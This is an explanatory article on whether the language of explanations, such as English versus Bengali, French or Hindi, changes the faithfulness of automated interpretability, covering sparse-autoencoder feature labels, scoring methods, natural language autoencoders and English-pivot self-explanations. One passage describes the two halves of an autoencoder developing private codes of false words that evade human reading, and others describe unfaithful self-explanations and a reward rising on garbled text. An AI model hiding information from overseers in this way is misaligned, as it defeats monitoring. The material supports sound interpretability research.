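# Does the language of an explanation change how faithful automated interpretability is?

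## How feature descriptions are written and scored, and where language enters

Automated interpretability uses one language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to describe in ordinary words what the internal parts of another respond to. Training a model on very large amounts of text produces millions of these parts, and nobody designs their functions. Someone auditing a model, for instance to find out whether it keeps track of a user's nationality, needs labels for the parts, but there are far too many for people to label by hand. Researchers therefore have a model write the labels and usually have another model grade them. Most of this happens in English, although many of the models under study also read and write other languages. It is hard to judge whether that affects the accuracy of the labels without knowing how they are written and graded.

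### From activations to features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it produces a long list of numbers for every token, called the activation, which represents what the model has computed so far about the token and its context.

Early work tried to explain a network's individual units, called neurons. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* presented GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. GPT-4 then used each description to predict how active the neuron would be at each token, and the description's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) point out in their survey of the field, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, that only about 1,000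 of the neurons scored at least 0.8. This is partly because most neurons become active in several unrelated contexts, so no short label fits them.

Researchers now mostly try to get round this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites activations in a more readable form. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, set out the usual definition. Write *h* for the activation, a list of *d* numbers. The SAE computes

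z = f(E h + b)

ĥ = D z + c

where E and D are matrices, b and c are lists of constants, and f is a simple function that sets most entries to zero. The first line turns *h* into a much longer list *z*, nearly all of it zeros. The second line rebuilds the activation from the few entries that remain. Training pushes the rebuilt ĥ as close to *h* as possible while keeping *z* sparse. Each position in *z* is a feature: its value is how strongly the feature is active on the token, and the matching column of D is the feature's direction inside the model. The hope is that each feature stands for one thing a person could name. But the SAE supplies only a number, and the name has to come from somewhere else.

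### Writing the description

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) introduced the procedure that many later studies follow, in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They worked mainly with SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 that have 16,000 or 131,000 features, a few dozen of which are active at a typical token.

They first run the model on 10 million tokens from the RedPajama-v2 corpus and record where each feature is active and how strongly. For each feature, they then pick 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it is active. They put double angle brackets around the words on which it is active, list the strengths underneath, and ask a describer model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, to state briefly what the passages have in common. One description reads "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence." Describing a million features cost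 about $200 at the prices of the time.

The quality of a label depends heavily on which passages the describer sees. The common practice is to show it the top activating passages, those on which the feature is strongest, which tends to produce clear but narrow labels. One of the features in the paper is active on "buffer" in its various senses, and also on "buff" and on Buffy, the television character. When the describer saw only the top passages, it wrote only about buffers, and the label scored 0.74 on detection. When it saw passages from the whole range of strengths, it also mentioned Buffy, and the score rose to 0.93. But the wider sample can also lower the score. For a feature related to food and leftovers, it led to a vague label about prepositions and possession that scored 0.54, hardly better than chance, while the label from the top passages scored 0.89.

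### Testing it: detection and fuzzing

A second model, the scorer, then receives the description and new passages without their activations. In detection, it reads five passages at a time and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in each one. In fuzzing, some words in each passage are bracketed, and the scorer predicts whether the feature is active on those words.

Fuzzing and detection scores can differ for the same label. Paulo and colleagues report a label about verbs that "link a subject to additional information", mostly in formal or descriptive prose, which scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer could recognise the verbs when they were marked, but it could not pick out which whole passages activated the feature, because almost any passage contains such a verb.

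In an invented example, a feature is active on text about rivers bursting their banks, and the describer writes "rivers flooding towns or farmland". The test uses 50 passages on which the feature is active and 50 on which it is not, the same size as the basic test in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026). The scorer answers yes to 38 of the active passages and 4 of the inactive ones, correctly rejecting the other 46. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, (38 + 46) / 100 = 0.84. Precision is the share of yes answers that are right, 38 / 42 = 0.90. Recall is the share of active passages that the scorer found, 38 / 50 = 0.76. The other two rows in the table show the same test for a label that is too broad and one that is too narrow.

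| Description given to the scorer | Hits (of 50) | False alarms (of 50) | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rivers flooding towns or farmland | 38 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| water | 48 | 20 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| floods on the Rhine | 20 | 0 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Judging by recall alone would favor "water", and judging by precision alone would favor the Rhine. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active on pictures of pets, for which "animal" has perfect recall and "dog" has perfect precision. Detection scores guard against both mistakes by counting both kinds of error, as does the fuzzing score on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. According to Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page, the fuzzing score averages the share of active cases that the scorer gets right and the share of inactive cases it gets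 right. With the first row's figures, that would be (0.76 + 0.92) / 2, again 0.84.

Guessing scores about 0.5, so the useful range is from there to 1. Paulo and colleagues found median scores of 0.74 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing for real features, compared with 0.51 for descriptions assigned at random.

These figures depend heavily on the choice of inactive passages. Most features are active in less than 0.1 per cent of the corpus, so a test set that is half active is very different from ordinary text. Suppose the flood feature is active in one passage in a thousand, and an auditor uses the label to search 100,000 passages. At the error rates in the first row, the scorer would find 76 of the 100 active passages and raise nearly 8,000 false alarms. Precision would drop from 0.90 to about 0.01.

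Random passages are also easy to reject, since even a sloppy label about floods will exclude a recipe or a football report. In a July 2024 post, EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo works, called random counterexamples a weak signal for precision. When its researchers had a model write new sentences to fit the descriptions, they found that for a significant fraction of the descriptions, none of the sentences activated the feature. Some newer work therefore adds harder cases. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes up to 50 passages on which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has the scorer, a recent Gemini model, sort documents into bins by how strongly the feature responds, which is harder than answering yes or no.

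### What a good score shows about faithfulness

The usual definitions of plausibility and faithfulness come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. A model trained to imitate human-written explanations will probably produce sensible ones, but they are not guaranteed to match its reasoning. The paper describes a convincing but false explanation as possibly the worst outcome when the explanation has legal consequences. A faithful description of a single feature matches what the feature actually does.

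Faithfulness comes in degrees, and no one can measure it directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the existing measures as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that a check must, at minimum, be able to refute the explanation. Detection meets this condition because a wrong label scores near 0.5 however well it reads. This makes detection a better test than asking people whether a label sounds right.

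Detection checks which inputs activate a feature but not how the active feature affects the model's output. Mainly for this reason, a good detection score doesn't establish that a description is faithful, although some researchers treat it as if it does. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), for example, reports median scores of 0.75 and 0.76 and concludes that most of its descriptions are faithful, which is a stronger claim than those scores support.

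Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested separately whether a description captures what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to its description, and five neutral ones. The description passed if the first five produced the higher average activation. For the output test, the researchers forced the feature to a high value while the model continued prompts such as "I think", and did the same with two other features picked at random. A judge model then picked which of the three sets of text matched the description, so random guessing would succeed a third of the time.

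Descriptions written from activating passages usually did best on inputs and worse on outputs. For one group of Gemma 2 features, they passed the output test 49 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for descriptions written from the words a feature promotes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the test is noisy, but the pattern held across several models. In one of their examples, a feature is active mainly on sentences about business and competition, and amplifying it pushes the model towards words for war. It takes both facts to see that the feature is for trade wars and bidding wars. A label such as "business competition" could score well on detection, yet an auditor relying on it would not expect the words for war. Paulo and colleagues similarly found that features with low fuzzing scores were, on average, slightly easier to describe by their effects.

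A detection score also depends on the feature and the scorer. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, argue that it is hard to separate the quality of the description from that of the feature, since even an excellent describer will get a poor score on a muddled feature. Smaller scorers also give lower scores to the same descriptions. Paulo and Belrose propose a test that uses no description, in which the evaluator sees four passages on which the feature is active and one on which it is not, and has to pick out the odd one. People did this correctly 64 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by guessing, and the scores of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 tracked the human ones closely, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The test is especially useful for questions about language because it removes the explanation's language as a possible source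 of error.

### Where language enters

Language enters the procedure at four points: the corpus that supplies the describer's passages, the description, the scorer's instructions together with the description it works from, and the test passages. The input language is the language of the text on which the feature is observed or tested, so the term covers both the corpus and the test passages. The explanation language is the language of the description, and the scoring language is the language of the material given to the scorer at the third point. Changing the language at any of these points can change the score, but for different reasons, which we can see with the flood feature by replacing English with Bengali at one point at a time.

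Changing the corpus gives the describer Bengali newspaper reports instead of English ones. If the feature is also active on river floods in the Bengali reports, the label should stay roughly the same, but if it is active on cyclone shelters and relief camps instead, the describer will write a different one. This comparison tests whether the evidence leads to the same label in both languages.

Changing the explanation language does not change the feature or the evidence the describer sees. If the describer reads the same English passages but writes its label in Bengali, a worse label would point to its command of Bengali or to how it summarises in that language. The same question arises for natural language autoencoders, a newer kind of system that turns an activation directly into text.

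To change the scoring language, a careful translator puts an existing label and the scorer's instructions into Bengali, and the scorer judges the same English passages as before. A lower score would suggest that the scorer understands Bengali less well than English, or that the translation lost something. It would not be evidence against the label itself.

The language of the test passages probably matters most to an auditor. For example, the label and instructions may stay in English while the scorer reads Bengali reports of floods. There is reason to expect some features to carry over, since earlier work found that equivalent sentences in different languages converge on shared representations in a model's middle layers. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) cites that work and reasons that if features track meaning across languages, their labels should hold across them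 too. But if the flood feature is active only on English words, the label "rivers flooding towns or farmland" is too broad, and the accurate label would be "English words for river floods".

The standard test could easily miss that mistake. If the feature is inactive on a Bengali flood report, a scorer following the label wrongly predicts that the feature is active, and this false positive lowers precision. But that happens only if the test set includes such a report, and a random draw from a mostly English corpus will almost never include one. The opposite error, a label that mentions only English when the feature is active in both languages, lowers recall, but only if the active test passages include some Bengali.

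Suppose a team in Dhaka runs the whole procedure in Bengali and the score falls from 0.84 to 0.65. The team has changed all four things at once. The feature might be narrower than its English label suggested, the describer might write poor Bengali, or the scorer might read it badly, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. To show an effect of explanation language, an experiment has to keep the other three things fixed.

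### English by default

Paulo and colleagues publish their prompts in full. The instructions for both the describer and the scorer are in English, and so are the sample passages. The describer's samples include idioms such as "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", and the scorer's are about American football. The prompts don't specify a language for the description or tell either model what to do with a passage in another language. The descriptions seem to be in English because the prompts are, though no one has stated this as a choice.

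The documentation for Delphi, the software library from the same project, is titled *Automated Interpretability*. It gives the default settings: a describer from the Llama 3.1 family, detection as the scorer in the sample command, and a corpus named SmolLM2-135M-10B. The corpus shares its name with a small language model that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face tags as English on its *SmolLM2-135M* page. The passages for the describer and the scorer come from the same stored activations, so the corpus determines the input language for both unless the user loads another dataset. Users can change the corpus, describer and scorer, and can request inactive passages that resemble the active ones, but the documentation lists no setting for language.

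Many people encounter feature descriptions on Neuronpedia. Its front page lets users search more than 50 million features and other directions by similarity to the text of their descriptions. A typical feature page for Gemma 2 draws its examples from 16,384 passages of 128 tokens in the Pile, a public corpus. Such corpora contain varying amounts of text in languages other than English, and the site's lists of recent descriptions show how the describer labels it. The *np_max-act-logits* page gives the label "chat logs and code" to a line of French chat asking what Etsy is. The *np_acts-logits-general* page gives "comport behavior" for a French passage about computers behaving like people, and "through" for a Chinese passage containing a word for "by this means".

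That last label may well be a correct translation, but a reader who sees only "through" cannot tell whether the feature responds to the English word, the Chinese word, or both. An English label for non-English text doesn't show the input language unless the describer mentions it.

In a few entries, the describer mistakenly published its working notes instead of a label, and these notes repeat the rules it was following. The label should have 3 to 20 words, avoid openings like "words related to", and begin in lower case unless the first word is a proper noun. None of the rules in the notes concern language, and the one on capitals has no meaning in Chinese or Arabic script. Neuronpedia's method also shows the describer which tokens the feature promotes in the model's output. In one set of notes, these were Russian, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi, and the describer called them "a bit of an outlier".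 It later translated several of them as "three", but then returned to candidates such as "labelled data fields", which it had drawn from the English passages. In another set, it put the non-English tokens aside and chose "famous titles and their continuation", which was fair because all the titles it was shown were English. We can't tell from two sets of notes how often this happens, and a model's written reasoning may not faithfully reflect how it chose its label. But the notes suggest how an English-speaking describer could fail to use multilingual evidence it was shown.

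Research papers seldom record the choice of language. Feldhus and Kopf tabulate 16 studies by the model under study, the source of the descriptions and the corpus, but not by language. The default to English can also spread to methods that no longer use passages. Meng and colleagues train a model to describe a feature from its direction alone, using Neuronpedia's descriptions as training examples. Their main measure of success is agreement with other descriptions from the same site. A model trained this way will tend to reproduce the patterns in those descriptions, presumably including the use of English.

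## Changing only the language of the explanation

No one appears to have published an experiment in which a describer labels the same features in several languages from the same passages and a scorer grades the labels. The studies that bring in other languages instead change the text the features respond to. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* collected activations on text in 15 languages, and *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* varied the language and script of its test sentences.

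*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) has nearly the right design, and translated labels could be added to it as one more condition. Its researchers had Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini label each feature from the same ten passages that activated it most strongly, then had Gemini Flash score both sets of labels. They also tried limiting labels to ten words instead of the usual sentence or two, and had a model reword each label three times without changing its meaning. According to the paper's subtitle, pipeline choices "dominate" the variation in scores.

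Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) found in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* that putting the describer's English prompt into a more natural form significantly improved its explanations of neurons. Translating a prompt into Bengali also rewords it, so a gap in faithfulness between English and Bengali labels would be weak evidence of a language effect unless it were larger than the gap between labels from two English versions of the prompt.

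Two experiments from 2026 come closest to changing only the language of the explanation. Researchers at Anthropic translated finished explanations of activations into French, and a group in India had models explain in English decisions about non-English text.

### Turning an activation into text and back

The French test used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which need neither example passages nor a dictionary of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built each NLA from two language models, both initialized as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a single activation, which is a list of numbers, and writes a text of under 500 tokens about it. The reconstructor then predicts the activation from that text alone. The closer the prediction is to the original activation,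 the more of the activation's information the text must contain.

To get an activation into the verbalizer, the researchers put a placeholder token in its prompt and swap the activation, suitably scaled, for the placeholder's own numbers. The reconstructor keeps only the model's layers up to the one that the activation came from, and a learned linear step turns its state at the last token into the rebuilt activation ĥ. The measure of quality is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

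FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation and ‖ ‖² means squared distance. If the average squared distance is 0.50 between activations and h̄, and 0.15 between activations and their rebuilt versions, then FVE is 1 − 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.70. Always guessing the average would give 0, and perfect recovery would give 1. The paper's NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

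In one demonstration, Claude Opus 4.6 read the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The verbalizer's text for the line break mentioned a rabbit, and Claude went on to end the couplet with "rabbit". The researchers then replaced the rabbit with a mouse and the carrots with cheese in the text. They rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to Claude's activation. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. So the meaning of an NLA's text can be connected to what the model does next.

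In the first stage of training, Claude Opus 4.5 reads text snippets and describes what a language model would need to keep track of at the point where each one breaks off. The NLA's verbalizer and reconstructor both learn from these descriptions. This stage alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for texts that lead to closer reconstructions, while the reconstructor keeps adjusting to the texts it receives.

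The reward has no term for English, or even for readability. In early runs without the first stage, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while FVE kept rising. The English seems to come from Claude's descriptions, which were written in response to a long English prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the style of those descriptions, short paragraphs with bold topic headings, persisted through the rest of training, and the language probably did too. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the output of this family of tools as "mostly English".

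English text can still carry information about other languages. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and applied them to English essays by writers with nine native languages. They asked Qwen for each writer's native language, wording the question in 32 ways. For almost every wording, Qwen answered more accurately from the NLA's texts than from the essay. But the essays were all in English, so the result doesn't show what an English explanation leaves out when the model reads Bengali.

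### Translating finished explanations into French

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worried that explanations could contain hidden codes. The verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, so they could come to rely on quirks of wording or layout that a human reader would never notice. An explanation could then score well even if its ordinary meaning had little effect on the score. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, which should all preserve meaning, and measured FVE again.

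These changes caused only small drops in FVE, and the drops did not grow over training. Rewriting the explanations to remove contradictions, or compressing them to two or three sentences, lowered FVE far more, as expected, because those changes remove information. The paper's text describes the drop for French only as "small" and gives no number.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports scores for similar changes, though not translation, using a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, an older Alibaba model. The score is related to FVE and measures how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original in direction. A perfect reconstruction gets 1, and one that matches the original no better than it would match some other activation gets 0.

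| Change to the explanation | Score | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 89% |
| Mask function words such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 | 83% |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 | 37% |
| Mask content words | 0.04 | 4% |

Meaning matters more here than exact wording. A competent French translation resembles a paraphrase, so a loss of about a tenth is a reasonable guess for this NLA.

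The French result is good evidence that the reconstructor can get much the same information from French as from English. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the explanation language, because the verbalizer wrote its explanation in English and the French was translated from that. Anything the English left out was therefore missing from the French too. The reconstructor does the job that a scorer does for feature descriptions, so translating its input tests the scoring language. Testing the explanation language would require a verbalizer that writes in French from the start.

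French is also an easy case because it is one of the languages models handle best, and it shares an alphabet and many words with English. The result may hold for Chinese or Arabic, but there is less reason to expect it for Bengali or Yoruba, which the reconstructor might process less accurately.

### A good reconstruction can come from false statements

Even for French, a small drop in FVE shows only that the translation preserved whatever the reconstructor uses, and that may have little to do with whether the explanation is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that reconstruction tests whether a text identifies an activation, which a text can do without describing the activation faithfully.

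Dingeto measured the difference by replacing one specific claim at a time with a false alternative and rebuilding the activation. Of 1,517 claims from the Qwen2.5-7B NLA, only about 2 per cent noticeably changed the reconstruction when replaced. Dingeto calls this a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive, but the result fits the table above, where the reconstructor relies mostly on the gist. A translator might therefore get names, dates or quantities wrong and barely lower the score, although auditors often need those details.

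Dingeto also built an artificial setting in which the exact content of every activation was known. The two halves of the NLA regularly developed private codes there, in which the verbalizer wrote false words and the reconstructor depended on them. In one example, the story had Mia in a forest with a compass, but the verbalizer put her at a market with a mirror. The reconstruction still scored 0.94, and it got worse when Dingeto replaced "market" or "mirror". The French test is good at catching codes that depend on spelling or layout, but a code that gives ordinary words the wrong meaning would probably survive translation, because a reconstructor that reads French could treat "marché" and "miroir" just as it treats the English words. Dingeto caught these codes by swapping in a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not report that check,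 so their French result does not rule out such a code.

In a replication on Qwen2.5-7B, researchers used Anthropic's released code to train two NLAs that differed only in what Claude wrote for the first stage. For one, Claude described the snippets as usual, while for the other it had to write statements that were related to the snippet but false. For example, given an advertisement for a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, it wrote that they came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. After the first stage, the NLA trained on false statements had an FVE of 0.33, against 0.61 for the other. By the end of training, the scores were almost equal, at 0.68 and 0.70.

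The NLA with the false start still made almost no correct claims after reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims that both NLAs made about 1,000 new snippets, and rated 0.7 per cent of them correct for this NLA and 7.6 per cent for the ordinary one. The ordinary NLA had begun reinforcement learning at 21 per cent, so its accuracy fell while its FVE rose. Both NLAs are small and were trained on little data. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 is much more accurate, with 64 per cent of its claims about themes and 24 per cent of its claims about details correct, but its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of either NLA in the replication.

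False statements can still lead to a good reconstruction, partly because Claude nearly always quoted the end of the snippet correctly, even when told to make everything false. The reconstructor depends heavily on that part. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's descriptions, the one about the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. This matters for the French test because translators often leave quoted words as they are. If that happened here, some of the words most useful to the reconstructor may not have changed language.

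FVE is somewhat related to whether an explanation is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, although the pattern was noisy in individual cases. Explanations also scored higher on their tests of informativeness as FVE rose. Bazzani and Mossing found that all of their measures improved over the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, the NLAs became worse at conveying the historical period of a book or the method behind a piece of mental arithmetic, even though reconstruction kept improving.

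Adding a reward for statements that a judge model could verify reduced false claims. This worked when the reward was applied briefly at the end of training, but applying it throughout made the explanations vague. The same reward could be used to train an NLA that writes in French or Bengali, but the judge would have to be reliable in that language. Without such a check, a French NLA with an FVE of 0.70 might be as truthful as an English one with the same score, or much less so.

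### Explaining decisions about Hindi text in English

Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpretation*, changed the language before the model produced anything. They studied self-explanations, in which a model justifies its own decision. A company might have its model classify Hindi complaints from customers and explain the classifications to an English-speaking office. This is called an English pivot, because the input is in another language and the explanation is in English.

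The experiment covers three tasks. In e-SNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. In FEVER, it checks a claim against a passage, and in HateXplain it classifies posts as hate speech, merely offensive or neither. The researchers translated all three datasets from English into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali, and tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on them.

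Every prompt asks for a label, one to three short pieces of evidence copied exactly from the input, and a brief explanation. With Hindi input, for example, the model has to explain itself in Hindi in one condition and in English in the other. The evidence stays in Hindi in both, so the same tests apply to both. There are three measures:

comprehensiveness = share of inputs whose label changes after masking the cited evidence

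sufficiency = share of inputs whose label stays the same after masking everything except the cited evidence

span agreement = 2 × (tokens that both the model and people cite) / (tokens the model cites + tokens people cite)

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both meant to measure faithfulness. Comprehensiveness is high when the model's decision depended on the evidence, and sufficiency is high when the evidence is enough on its own. Span agreement is a proxy for plausibility. If the model cites four tokens and people cite six, with three in common, span agreement is 2 × 3 / (4 + 6) = 0.60. Bilingual raters also scored how convincing a sample of the explanations were, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.67 with span agreement.

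Switching to English explanations lowered comprehensiveness in all 24 combinations of task, language and model. The drop was statistically significant in 19 of them, and most of the other five were in Bengali. Accuracy never changed by more than 0.01, so the models were still processing the input about equally well. The table shows some of the results for Qwen, with the native-language explanation first and the English one second.

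| Input and task | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Span agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, e-SNLI | 0.719 → 0.461 | 0.253 → 0.387 | 0.417 → 0.467 | 0.811 → 0.806 |
| Hindi, FEVER | 0.579 → 0.101 | 0.334 → 0.612 | 0.197 → 0.243 | 0.741 → 0.735 |
| Chinese, FEVER | 0.931 → 0.500 | 0.124 → 0.389 | 0.255 → 0.198 | 0.754 → 0.749 |
| Bengali, HateXplain | 0.668 → 0.613 | 0.274 → 0.332 | 0.359 → 0.280 | 0.676 → 0.672 |

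The size of the effect depends a lot on the model. Averaged over tasks and languages, comprehensiveness fell by 0.21 for Qwen and by 0.08 for Llama. On Hindi FEVER, where Qwen's score collapsed, Llama's fell only from 0.247 to 0.199.

Span agreement rose in 16 of the 24 combinations: six of eight on e-SNLI, six of eight on FEVER, but only four of eight on HateXplain. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that English pivots often make an explanation look better while tying it less closely to the decision, and that on hate speech they frequently make it worse in both respects. In one of their examples, Llama classifies a Chinese post that uses a slur, calls a group trash and says they should get out of the city. Its Chinese explanation cites the slur, and masking the cited evidence changes the label from hate speech to offensive. Its English explanation leaves out the slur and cites the words about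 trash and getting out, and masking those words does not change the label.

An unlucky choice of prompt is unlikely to explain these results. Banerjee and colleagues repeated the e-SNLI experiment with five wordings of each prompt. For Hindi on Qwen, comprehensiveness varied by about 0.03 across wordings, while the gap between the two languages was 0.258. The scores also hardly changed when they asked for the explanation before the evidence. They reason that the instruction to write in English is in the prompt from the start, so it can influence everything the model writes, including its choice of evidence.

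### How far to trust the masking tests

The paper's main example shows how the tests work and what can go wrong with them. The input is two Hindi sentences. The first says that it was raining, so a woman took an umbrella and left the house, and the second says that she used an umbrella because of the rain. Qwen correctly answers that the first entails the second. When explaining itself in Hindi, it cites two phrases, "it was raining" and "took an umbrella". Masking both changes the answer to neutral, so the example counts as 1 towards comprehensiveness. When explaining itself in English, Qwen cites only the rain. Masking that phrase doesn't change the answer, so the example counts as 0.

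According to Banerjee and colleagues, the umbrella phrase was probably driving the decision, and the English explanation was fluent but cited the wrong evidence. But the researchers masked two phrases in the Hindi condition and only one in the English condition. If they had masked only the rain phrase in the Hindi condition, the answer might not have changed there either. The English explanation cited less evidence, which may have made it less faithful, but the example doesn't show that the phrase it did cite mattered any less.

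The example has other problems. The paper presents it as a case where the evidence agrees well with human judgement, but span agreement fell from 0.67 in Hindi to 0.50 in English. An appendix discusses almost the same pair of sentences, without the words about leaving the house. There, Qwen cites both phrases in both conditions, so the masked text would be identical.

The same problem could affect the overall results. The prompts allow one to three short pieces of evidence of varying length, and the researchers did not keep the number of masked words equal. Masking fewer words will usually change fewer answers. If English explanations tend to include less evidence, comprehensiveness would fall even if the model chose that evidence just as well.

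Shorter evidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because sufficiency rose in all 24 combinations. If the model had cited less evidence, it would have had less text to work from when everything else was masked, so its answers should have changed more often and sufficiency should have fallen. In the hate-speech example, the model even cited a longer stretch of text in the English condition than in the Chinese one.

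The English instruction may have led the model to choose less important evidence, as Banerjee and colleagues argue, or the model's answers may just have been harder to change when it had to explain itself in English. Both explanations fit the two measures. In Hindi e-SNLI, masking the cited evidence changed 72 per cent of Qwen's answers in the native condition and 46 per cent in the English one. Masking everything else changed 75 per cent and 61 per cent. Comprehensiveness fell and sufficiency rose in all 24 combinations, so in every one, answers changed less often in the English condition whichever part of the input was hidden.

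Banerjee and colleagues treat the all-English condition as roughly an upper limit on the quality of explanations. Yet on FEVER, Qwen's comprehensiveness was only 0.271 with English input and English explanations, compared with 0.931 when both were in Chinese. This is probably because almost any damage to the Chinese input was enough to change Qwen's answer, not because its explanations are more than three times as faithful in Chinese.

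*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises a similar doubt about applying such tests to self-explanations at all, because language models are so sensitive to their input that removing a comma can change the output. As a baseline, the researchers could mask the same number of randomly chosen words under each instruction and count how many answers changed. If subtracting that baseline removed the gap between Hindi and English explanations, the gap would have come from differences in how stable the answers were. A remaining gap would make the case against English pivots much stronger.

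Span agreement avoids this problem because it doesn't involve masking. It compares the cited words with the same human evidence in both conditions. For Chinese e-SNLI on Llama, it rose from 0.129 to 0.379 when the explanation switched to English, so the model must have cited different words. This is good evidence that the explanation language can change the reasons a model gives, but it is less certain whether the new reasons are less faithful.

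The result has further limits because a machine translation system produced all the non-English text. Bilingual annotators checked 50 examples per language and found that 86 to 92 per cent fully preserved the meaning, with Bengali the lowest. Translation errors can't easily explain the gap between the two conditions, since both used the same inputs. But translated English posts are a poor substitute for what people write in Hindi or Arabic, especially where the task depends on slang and insults. The two models are also small and date from 2024, and in larger models the choice of evidence may depend less on the language of the explanation.

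### Translating a label or writing it in another language

The French test found almost no effect of language, while the English-pivot experiment by Banerjee and colleagues found a consistent one. These results are compatible because the language changed at different stages. In the French test, the translator started after the verbalizer had generated the explanation, so the content was already set. In the English-pivot experiment, the model was given the output language before it selected its evidence, so the language could affect which evidence it selected as well as how it worded the explanation.

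Translating a feature's English label into Bengali is different from asking the describer to write the label in Bengali. A good translation of "rivers flooding towns or farmland" keeps its meaning. A describer asked to write in Bengali, given the same English passages, might instead produce "monsoon damage", which could fit them better or worse.

The effect may well be weaker than for self-explanations. A model justifying its own decision has to pick out the evidence itself, and its account may have little to do with how it reached the decision. A describer works from outside the model, using passages with the active words already marked, so it has less freedom to choose different evidence. But it still has to decide what the passages have in common, and that choice could depend on the language.

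An NLA that writes in another language would be fairly easy to build. The replication on Qwen2.5-7B changed only Claude's instructions for the first stage, and the same method would work with an instruction to write in French. But a limit on length would complicate the comparison between languages. The replication limited explanations to 150 tokens, and reinforcement learning soon removed whatever did not help the reconstruction. When Claude added a sentence about destroying Carthage to all its descriptions, the verbalizer dropped it within 100 rounds. Models usually need more tokens to write a sentence in Bengali than in English, so a Bengali verbalizer with the same limit would have to leave more out. A lower FVE could then reflect how the model splits words into tokens rather than any difficulty in describing activations in Bengali.

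For ordinary feature descriptions, the main difficulty is that a Bengali label normally goes to the scorer in Bengali, so the explanation language and the scoring language change together. Translating the labels can separate the two. The describer writes one label in each language, and the scorer receives each label both in the original and in translation. The test passages stay the same, and the instructions are in the same language as the version of the label being scored. The detection scores below are invented.

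| | Scorer reads English | Scorer reads Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Describer wrote in English | 0.84 (original) | 0.74 (translation) |
| Describer wrote in Bengali | 0.78 (translation) | 0.76 (original) |

Within each column, the scoring language stays the same. When the scorer reads English, the label written in Bengali scores 0.06 lower than the one written in English, but it also has the disadvantage of being translated. When the scorer reads Bengali, the label written in Bengali scores 0.02 higher, but the English label is now the translated one. If translation lowers scores by about the same amount in both directions, averaging the two differences cancels out its effect, so writing the label in Bengali changes the score by (−0.06 + 0.02) / 2 = −0.02. A team that compared only the two original labels would see a drop from 0.84 to 0.76, which is four times as large, mostly because the scorer's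 language changed too.

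## Whether a description holds when the same content appears in another language

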